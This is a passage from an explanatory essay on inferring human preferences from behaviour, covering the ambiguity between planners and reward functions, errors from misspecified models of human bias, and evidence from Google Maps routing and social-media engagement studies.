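This is a worst case, and it depends on letting the reward vary with where an action happens to lead. Guarantees are still possible under narrower conditions, such as those of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. A learner that assumed people don't enjoy falling over would also avoid the problem on the shortcut, but that assumption would have to come from something other than Ana's choices.

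Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each can rule out reward functions that the other can't. Within a single environment, though, most sources leave similar ambiguities. Comparisons leave less if people will compare any two fragments of behaviour, including single steps. We could ask Ana whether she would rather cross the bridge once or do nothing, leaving out the beach and the walk home, and her answers would reveal the padding. But she might not be able to judge a crossing without thinking about the beach.

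### Dropping the assumption of rationality

So far we have assumed that the learner is given Ana's planner, the process that turns her reward function into actions. Either she always chose the best action, or she made errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the case where the learner must infer the planner too. They look for pairs of a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy.

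Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The one-line proof combines any reward function with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs Ana's policy.

They then describe three pairs that they call degenerate:

- The *indifferent* planner does what Ana does whatever the reward function is, and the reward is 0 everywhere. On this account Ana wants nothing, and walks along the river much as water flows down it.
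- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for anything else. On this account she has never made a mistake, even on the day she boarded the wrong train.
- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for anything else. On this account she always does what she least wants.

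All three pairs predict Ana's behaviour perfectly, but they imply very different things for a machine meant to help her. If the indifferent pair is right, nothing the machine does matters. If the greedy pair is right, the machine should make sure she carries on exactly as she is, and if the anti-greedy pair is right, it should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do. Closing the bridge wouldn't show which pair is right, because Ana's full policy already includes what she would do with the bridge closed, and all three pairs reproduce that policy.

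Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify the risk. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function compatible with everything Ana does under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

### Why simpler explanations don't win

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program for any pair that fits Ana's behaviour can produce her policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no such program can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. But we can build each of the three degenerate pairs by adding a few lines to that shortest program, which makes all three about as simple as a pair that fits her behaviour can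 be.

The argument then depends on a realistic pair being longer. Armstrong and Mindermann say it would be, because it has to specify which of Ana's actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A policy contains only what they would pay. A realistic pair must also specify how much of the price was due to bias, separately for chocolate and wine.

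This is the weakest step, and they call it a conjecture. If Ana's brain does pursue certain goals imperfectly, the shortest program for her behaviour might be a description of those goals and imperfections. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the realistic one, and a preference for simplicity would lead to the right pair. The argument may also prove too much. An empty universe with a law that lists every event would fit all the observations in physics, yet few physicists worry that preferring simple theories will lead them to that one.

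Even if the realistic pair were the shortest, it would be shorter by only a few lines, and writing the programs in a different language could reverse the result. Another pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. It reverses the sign of every reward in the realistic pair and reverses the planner to match, so that Ana hates everything she seems to love but pursues it with her usual skill and lapses. This pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only about two minus signs longer. A learner that favours simplicity therefore has almost no reason to prefer Ana's values to their exact opposite.

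Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair and, with a further assumption, doesn't exclude the other two either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a learner could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

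### How people read each other

People infer each other's aims all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, adds that people rely heavily on empathy, projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto the person they are trying to understand.

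The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who in 1974 gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

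Asking Ana what she wants would add nothing to a complete record of her behaviour, which already includes everything she would say. The learner would still need some reason to treat "I love the river" as a report of what she wants and not just as another action. Under the greedy pair, she says it because she gets a point for saying it. Armstrong compares this to hearing a dishonest politician's speech, from which we can learn something about the politician but which nobody should take literally.

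In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough to get started. Someone tells the algorithm that a particular error is a bias, or that people are at least weakly rational. The algorithm uses these hints to work out what people mean by "preference", and can then learn about people from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. The algorithm's categories match ours on the labelled examples but differ elsewhere, and making the algorithm more intelligent wouldn't fix this.

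Today's language models can discuss preferences and biases much as people do, which supports the optimistic scenario in familiar cases. But they learned this from text whose writers had already made the normative assumptions. Learning from such text is a good way to acquire assumptions people share, but it can't settle cases where people disagree.

Corrections also add information. In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. If their underlying preferences are the same in both, the difference must come from bias, but this is another assumption, and it fails when people approve of things because others expect them to.

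Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that any method for learning rewards from people's choices between two outputs assumes a model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model can lead to a poor reward function. They tested whether they could influence people to express preferences in line with the assumed model.

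Brain data would let us look at the planner directly. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls, matching his bet so that they both show their cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She would call in either case, but her calculations would differ, so someone who could inspect them could tell which motive she had.

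That works only if the inspector knows what each part of the calculation stands for. A variable in a computer program might be accurately labelled "probability of winning", but neurons have no labels, and a neuroscientist who supplies them must decide which activity counts as wanting something and which as a mistake in getting it. The neuroscientist would still have to make that decision even though brain data could rule out many planners, since Ana's brain presumably contains no lookup table of everything she will ever do.

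### Which assumptions would be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows only that learning values from behaviour requires assumptions, and they say their result is "no reason for despair". Fairly modest assumptions exclude the strangest explanations. If we assume that Ana wants something and gets it more often than chance would allow, we can rule out the indifferent, anti-greedy and sign-flipped pairs. If we also assume that her rewards depend only on a short list of features such as time, effort and scenery, we can rule out the greedy pair, because "whatever Ana does" isn't on the list. Maximum causal entropy IRL already makes stricter versions of both assumptions, through noisy rationality and its list of features.

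Many combinations of what a person wants and how they pursue it would still fit the record, and more behaviour can test our assumptions about the two only together. If the learner predicts Ana's actions badly, something in its model is wrong, but her actions alone don't show whether she wanted something the model leaves out or pursued what she wanted badly. Even a perfect record of her walks wouldn't show whether Tuesday's detour to the bakery was a preference or a lapse. We could let Ana decide, but that would assume her considered opinion counts for more than her habit.

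## What happens when the learner misunderstands the person or the record is incomplete?

Any assumption a learner makes about how people choose will be partly wrong. The learner may also be wrong about what a person knows, what they can do or how far ahead they plan, and the record may leave out a fact the person acted on. The learner can still predict behaviour quite well despite any of these problems, which makes them hard to notice.

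### Alice and the paper

Steinhardt and Evans work through the effects of one wrong assumption, using an example in which Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R for finishing, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She can't get R after the ninth day. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth. The learner has to estimate R from these nine choices.

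Two models were run on the same set of Alice's choices. The first assumes that she is noisily rational, with an unknown amount of noise. The second also allows for her being a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone who gives extra weight to whatever is about to happen. The usual formula divides the value of an event d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures the strength of the effect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the typical example of a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

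Such a person can care a great deal about a task and still leave it until the last minute. Suppose the work is worth −1 to Alice, finishing is worth 5, the reward arrives three days after the work, and k is 1. Working today is worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.50, because the extra day halves the unpleasantness of the work but reduces the reward by only a fifth. So she plans to work tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't delay any longer, and she writes the paper because 0.25 is better than nothing.

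The first model can't represent this. A fully rational Alice would either write the paper on the first day, because waiting only makes her worse off, or never write it. Each day of waiting is therefore evidence that the paper isn't worth the effort, and after six days the model assigns a probability of nearly 1 to R being less than 1. When Alice does the work on the ninth day, the model treats the whole sequence as random error, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. The second model never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the models, so more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the first one.

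An assistant that trusted the first model on day six might drop the paper from Alice's to-do list. But a learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting everywhere would make other mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the student misjudged how long the work would take. A learner looking for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

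### What people don't know, and what they are working towards

Other errors arise when the learner assumes that people know things they don't. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the learner assumes they knew, it may infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans add the case of someone who takes a drug that is well known to be useless. This person may believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A learner that sees only keystrokes and doesn't account for forgetting might infer that people who keep forgetting their passwords intend to reset them. Wrong assumptions about ability cause similar errors. If the learner assumes that Ana could cycle to work, but she never learned to ride, it will infer that she strongly dislikes cycling.

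Long plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy the work predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if an error in timing makes it wrong on two days, it scores 98%. Training that rewards only accurate prediction will then favour the first model, although it is wrong about what the person wants. As plans get longer, a smaller share of the predictions depends on the goal.

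One might object that a model that includes the person's goal should predict better every day, not only on the last, because people who work towards a goal work differently from people who enjoy the work. A student revising for an exam, for example, skips the chapters that won't come up. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but point to a case where similar reasoning failed. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet language models that built in tree structure predicted the next word less well than models that treated a sentence more or less as a string. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the person's goal, such as what happens on day 100, but this requires knowing which predictions those are.

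Most records also show only parts of long plans, because short snapshots of many people are much more common than a continuous history of one. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls that question new people each time. If Hillary Clinton's support rises by two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, two people who do different things on the same day may have different goals, or may be at different stages of the same plan.

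Shah and colleagues ran an experiment in which the learner that predicted best found out almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. They simulated walkers on small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and the learner had to infer the rewards from the walkers' policies. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it planned its route using the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each learner predicted the walker's moves after they rearranged the walls. These are the results for a walker who always planned perfectly:

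| How the learner modelled the walker's planning | Moves predicted | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| An exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| A neural network trained on walkers with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| A neural network with no starting assumptions | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores. The network with no starting assumptions predicted best for all twelve kinds of walker in the experiment, but collected 2.6% of the reward with each of them. Since this figure didn't vary with the walker, the network had probably put almost everything it learned into its model of planning rather than into the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can always do this.

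### When the record leaves out what the person knew

Doctors choose treatments using what they see and hear, but a database records only part of it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study, illustrates the problem with blood pressure. Suppose treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the database doesn't include blood pressure. In a standard learner's data, all patients look identical, and 75% of them receive B. Under the noisy choice formula, B's reward is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 higher than A's, and every choice of A counts as a mistake. A machine that acted on this reward function would give everyone B, which is wrong for a quarter of the patients.

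The doctors may instead have made no mistakes but known something missing from the database, which would explain the data equally well. Benac and colleagues chose to trust the doctors and set out to measure how much hidden information the doctors would have needed for their choices to be nearly optimal.

The method first fits an ordinary reward function with maximum causal entropy IRL, using only the recorded facts. It then freezes that reward function and gives each patient's stay in intensive care its own hidden factor, a set of numbers that raise or lower the reward of particular treatments when the patient's measurements are close to particular values. It adjusts the factors to match the doctors' actions as closely as possible, with a penalty for large factors. The average size of the factors is its estimate of how much information is missing.

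In simulated tasks where the researchers knew what was missing, the average size was 1.2 when a single hidden fact determined whether the demonstrator should go left or right. It was 2.7 when two independent hidden facts governed two separate turns. So the size increases with the amount of hidden information, at least in simple cases.

They then used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital by patients with acutely low blood pressure. Each hour, the clinicians gave intravenous fluid, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither. The table shows how often each method matched the clinicians' decisions.

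| Facts given to the learner | Conventional IRL | With a hidden factor per stay | Average size of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and some weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Missing information may not account for the gap between 63% and 89%, because the method fits each stay's factor to the same decisions it is then tested on. Each stay has 120 adjustable numbers, one for each combination of 30 reference points and four treatments, while the average stay contains only about 59 hourly decisions. The penalty keeps many of these numbers close to zero, but Benac and colleagues acknowledge that a factor could in principle encode the whole sequence of actions. It could also absorb a doctor's mistakes or habits, because the method assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal. Accuracy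 also reaches about 90% however little information about the patient the learner is given.

The size of the factor is better evidence. It changes as a measure of missing information should, falling from 13.7 to 5.6 when the learner receives all the measurements and hardly changing when the learner receives only the weakly predictive ones. A stricter test would fit the factor to the first half of each stay and predict the second half. Success would still show only that something stable about the stay had influenced the treatment, which could be the patient's condition or the doctor on duty.

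### How large the errors can be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the learner's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward function when the task has a continuous range of actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any recorded actions and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function the learner gets very wrong.

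In a version of their simplest example, a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. People who like high settings behave as the learner expects. So do people who like very low settings, except that they are a billion times likelier than expected to stop at one exact spot, say 0.9. The spot is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the record contains only a single setting of 0.9, the best explanation is that the person likes low settings, and the learner will conclude that they like high ones.

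Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, since the quirk has to occur exactly where the data happen to fall. More reassuringly, they also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error in the reward function is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person. The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never turns a person away from it, so someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. This condition doesn't always hold, and they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

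Their experiments fit the reassuring result. Simulated walkers who slightly underestimated their risk of slipping, or were slightly too short-sighted, caused only small errors in the inferred rewards. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where the pad was, but its errors shrank steadily as the researchers blended in a model of how the players really behaved. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's position, and the blending moved its model of the players straight towards their real behaviour, a direction that someone trying to improve a model of human behaviour in general wouldn't know.

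Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They and Hong and colleagues disagree partly because they measure error differently. Suppose two roads are equally fast and 51% of drivers take the coastal one, but a slight fault in the learner's model has the same effect as if the figure were 49%. The inferred value of the coast changes from +0.04 to −0.04. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of rewards, which is tiny. Skalse and Abate's measure depends on how the two reward functions rank policies, and here the ranking is reversed, so the error is as large as it can be. They object to plain distance because multiplying every reward by 100 produces a distant reward function with the same ranking, while a very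 small change can reverse the ranking.

Which measure is more useful depends on why the drivers are so evenly split. If they barely care about the coast, sending them the wrong way does little harm. If they care a lot but choose carelessly, it does much more harm. We can't tell which is true from their choices alone. Skalse and Abate have a stronger case against two of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. The other is the condition about chocolate and vanilla. Hong and colleagues don't establish whether people typically meet it.

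Skalse and Abate compared the standard models of choice in an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no misspecification. One that assumes noisy rationality tolerates much more, because it still finds the best policy if people take the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their errors. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she kept waiting when the best action was to start at once. Maximum causal entropy IRL falls between the two. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of where actions lead.

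### When a bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour, as long as the learner knows what the bias is. In one of their examples, a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer their preference.

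The same is true of Alice. With the invented numbers above, she works on the last day only if finishing is worth more than 4 to her, and she puts it off until then only if it is worth less than 10. A learner with an accurate model of how she discounts the future could infer that R is between 4 and 10. If a fully rational Alice wrote the paper on the first day, the learner could infer only that R was more than about 1. But the benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. A learner that modelled the optimist as rational might infer from the risk he took that he doesn't mind falling into holes.

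### Modelling and learning biases

Evans and colleagues built two departures from rationality into the learner, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The learner, a version of Bayesian IRL, gives a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting, not only to each reward function. In one example, a person walking to lunch takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. In another, the walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The learner can explain the first walker as someone who didn't foresee the temptation and the second as someone who did. It also gives some probability to other explanations, such as that the second walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

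Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three walks by the same person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' learner gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the human judges (±7 points) thought so too, so the learner was about as unsure as people are. The walker was fictional, so there was no true preference to check either against. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a better standard than human judgement.

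When researchers specify the possible biases by hand, the learner can consider only the ones they thought to include. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. In one version, a neural network learns how a walker plans by training on 7,000 grids where the walker's rewards are known. The learner then uses the network to infer the rewards on 1,000 other grids. Another version has no known rewards, so it starts from a network that plans well, assuming the walker is close to rational.

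Averaged over the twelve kinds of walker, which included hyperbolic discounters and overconfident walkers, the version with known rewards collected about 90% of the available reward and the version without them about 86%. The same kind of network collected 80% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect choices. Learning the bias therefore helped, but the earlier table shows how much reward was lost by using a network when the walker planned perfectly. The exact planner collected under 9% when the walker made random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, learners need some combination of data and built-in knowledge of human biases. Both versions also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which may not hold for someone who plans more carefully about money than about sleep.

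In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of planning. The training examples paired behaviour with the correct rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method collected nearly all the available reward for every kind of walker.

Reward inference can work even when the recorded behaviour doesn't attempt the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots trained with standard imitation methods ended no closer to the goal than they started.

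These results depended on a simulator that supplied the true rewards for 1,280 training tasks, and on test behaviour of the same kind as the training behaviour. In a similar test with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the robot closed just 2% of the distance. Learning human values this way would require someone to supply the correct reward function for many real people in real situations, and anyone who could do that would have much less need for IRL. Games with a fixed score could provide some examples, but the learner would then have to assume that people pursue what they care about the same way they pursue points.

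All these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But someone who joins a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) showed how little an observer can infer about such a person. If we assume only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can identify their favourite and nothing more. For example, a person who picks thrillers every night may dislike all other films, or may like every genre equally.

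The observer can do better if the person gradually settles into noisy rationality, because the observer can then use the person's occasional choice of a comedy to infer how much less they enjoy comedies than thrillers. If the person learns quickly enough, observing four times as many choices roughly halves the observer's average error. These are theorems about idealised people, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits on how people think.

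Standard IRL assumes that people take all future rewards into account. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead allowed how far ahead a person looks to vary from moment to moment. They used data from 52 volunteers who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. In the crossing game, their method inferred shorter foresight near cars. On episodes held back for testing, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, up from 54.9% with standard adversarial IRL, and 71.8% of the drivers', up from 62.9%.

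Simply copying the players' behaviour predicted more of their actions than either method did, 68.9% for the pedestrians and 79.4% for the drivers. The more realistic planner had little effect on the inferred rewards. They correlated with the standard method's rewards at about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, not far from the agreement between two training runs of the same method. The more realistic planner's better predictions therefore seem to come mostly from a better account of how the players planned. The agreement between the two sets of rewards doesn't show that either set is what the players wanted.

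## What do platform logs show about what people want?

Platform logs record both the options on a person's screen and the choice they made, which few other records do. For example, an online shop's log lists the twelve kettles on a page, with their prices and order, and the one the customer clicked. Anyone learning about shopping from a film has to guess which kettles the customer noticed. The shop's log also covers millions of customers, who don't have to do anything extra.

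Logs can also follow one person for years, unlike election polls that question new people each time. If 30% of trips through a junction take the coast road, the same three drivers in ten may always take it, or every driver may take it three days in ten. The company can check which is true if the log links each trip to an account.

But even a long history is incomplete, and it tends to miss the same kinds of events. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. The log contains all the reading, but probably not the exam, the passing grade or the internship that followed. The student's emails may mention these, but far less often than the log records the reading. As with the 99 days of boring work, a learner might conclude that the student enjoys the reading for its own sake.

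Logs should therefore work best when the platform can record a whole task, from the first choice to the result. Driving with a navigation app on comes close to this.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, treated the world's roads as a single MDP with 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, each action is a turn onto the next stretch, and each trip ends at a known destination. The learning algorithm had to estimate how much drivers want to avoid each stretch, given its usual travel time, distance, speed limit, surface and road type.

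The researchers trained on 110 million trips and kept another 10 million for testing. The drives averaged 9.7 km and about 100 stretches of road. Experts in route data helped the researchers remove trips that contained loops, were unusually long or had poor GPS positions.

The method is related to maximum causal entropy IRL but is faster. Its best-performing version applies the noisy choice formula to the next ten stretches of road and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. Ordinary route-finding software can calculate the second part quickly, so training was 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this also describes drivers better, because people may weigh up many nearby options and have only a rough idea of the rest. The evidence for that is thin, since maximum causal entropy IRL predicted almost as many routes (50.1% against 50.3%).

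Learning rewards also had a practical advantage over copying drivers' turns. A policy that copies turns needs a next turn for every combination of location and destination, but the reward for a stretch of road is the same wherever the driver is going. Google can therefore calculate it once and use it to plan any trip.

The table shows how often each method predicted a driver's entire route correctly.

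| Method | Nine test areas | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| IRL, using a neural network and the facts about each road | 46.3% | – |
| The same, plus a separate reward for every stretch of road | 50.3% | 49.6% |

Google reports the worldwide rise from 42.8% to 49.6% as a 16% improvement. The test is strict, because one different turn in a hundred counts as a miss. The score for overlap between the predicted and actual routes, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

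These are good predictions, but it is less clear what the rewards represent. In the nine test areas, more than half of the improvement over the hand-tuned method came from giving every stretch of road its own reward, which takes about 360 million numbers worldwide. Some of those numbers compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the learner gave the gated stretch a large bonus to match their routes. The bonus presumably doesn't reflect a preference for the gate. It makes up for a wrong model of where people could drive, because the learner could adjust only the rewards. If the owner started closing the gate, the bonus would keep sending drivers to it.

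Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their efforts to clean the data, the system will learn "some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences", which they attribute to noisy and poorly chosen routes. The cleaning may also have removed some real preferences. A loop may be a wrong turn or a drive taken for pleasure, and removing every loop assumes that people drive only to get somewhere.

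### Trips made with directions on

All these trips come from the app's active navigation mode, so the drivers were receiving directions as they drove. A driver who takes the suggested route may prefer it, or may just be following instructions in an unfamiliar town.

We can see the effect at the two invented junctions, where 88% of drivers took the fast road when the slow one was ordinary and 70% did when the slow one ran along the coast, which puts the value of the coastal view at 2.9 minutes of driving. If half the drivers at each junction instead followed an app that always suggested the fast road, and the other half chose as before, the shares would rise to 94% and 85%. The same calculation would then value the view at only 1.8 minutes. An app that learned from these trips would favour the fast road even more strongly.

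The published results don't show how large this effect is, because the accuracy figures don't separate drivers who followed the app's suggestion from those who rejected it. Rejections would be more informative, since those drivers gave up an easy default, although some will have missed a turn. The hand-tuned method matched only 43% of trips, but this is weak evidence that drivers often ignore advice, because the app may have recommended different routes. The method relied on typical traffic, while a live app can respond to the traffic that day.

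The sample probably also underrepresents everyday journeys, where drivers know the alternatives best, because people often leave navigation off when they know the way. Barnes and colleagues left out walking and cycling too. Google's privacy requirements rule out releasing the trips. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders can't check the sample or Google's account of what its drivers prefer.

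### Clicks, viewing time and replies

Drivers can take a road that the app didn't suggest, but on social media, software chooses nearly everything a user sees. The review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts Twitter (now X) at around 42 million daily users, who together write about 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred. The log lists the alternatives on the screen, but a user can't choose a post that the software left out.

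Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. People click before they have seen the content, so a click shows what they expected from the headline or picture. Viewing time shows more about whether a video met those expectations, but it can increase without the viewer deciding anything, because the next video starts automatically or the viewer has left the room.

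*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what users engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked each person about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

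Overall, people liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). But they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. The ranked posts were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and they made readers feel worse about that side.

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a learner with only the log would infer that users prefer that ranking. This inference would be roughly right for posts in general but wrong for political posts, if we take people's word for what they want.

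Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the 20 or so posts each person had seen according to that person's answers, to test what would happen if a platform relied on stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This could reflect a considered wish to avoid abuse or the pleasure of agreeing with people, and a yes-or-no question about each post can't distinguish the two. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged each post separately, including some they might normally have scrolled past.

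Some kinds of engagement seem to be better evidence than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared how each of 715 American users of X ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values a language model identified in posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly, and −1 that they were exact opposites.

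| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Answered with a reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Posts from the accounts people followed also matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the main problem. People often reply to a post to argue with it, but the ranking favours posts they are likely to reply to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may then see more posts like it and argue with those too.

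This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether it is the cause. Their figures for people's own actions come from 961 actions by just 149 people. In a second study, the correlation between Republicans' values and the promoted posts was slightly positive. The good result for followed accounts also needs some caution because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people are more likely to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. Even the most deliberate choices in the log therefore partly reflect what the platform showed people.

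### Staying longer than you meant to

Most people have at some point spent an hour on their phone and wished they hadn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably think the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it somewhere else. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

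Their model gives each user two sets of preferences, an impulsive one called system 1 and a considered one called system 2. After each post or video, there is a probability *p* that system 1 prompts the user to continue to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise, the user decides whether to stay based on system 2. The user also relies on system 2 to decide whether to open the app, taking into account how the visit is likely to go.

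Each item is worth *v* on average to system 2, until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability *q* that it is still interested. Every item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items, and system 1 then adds another p/(1 − p) that are worth nothing to system 2. This gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

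benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.9 and p is 0. The user looks at ten items, gains 0.5 from each and leaves. The platform then tries out two changes:

| | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 5 |
| Items that stay interesting for longer (q about 0.93) | 14 | 7 |
| Items that are harder to stop watching (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |

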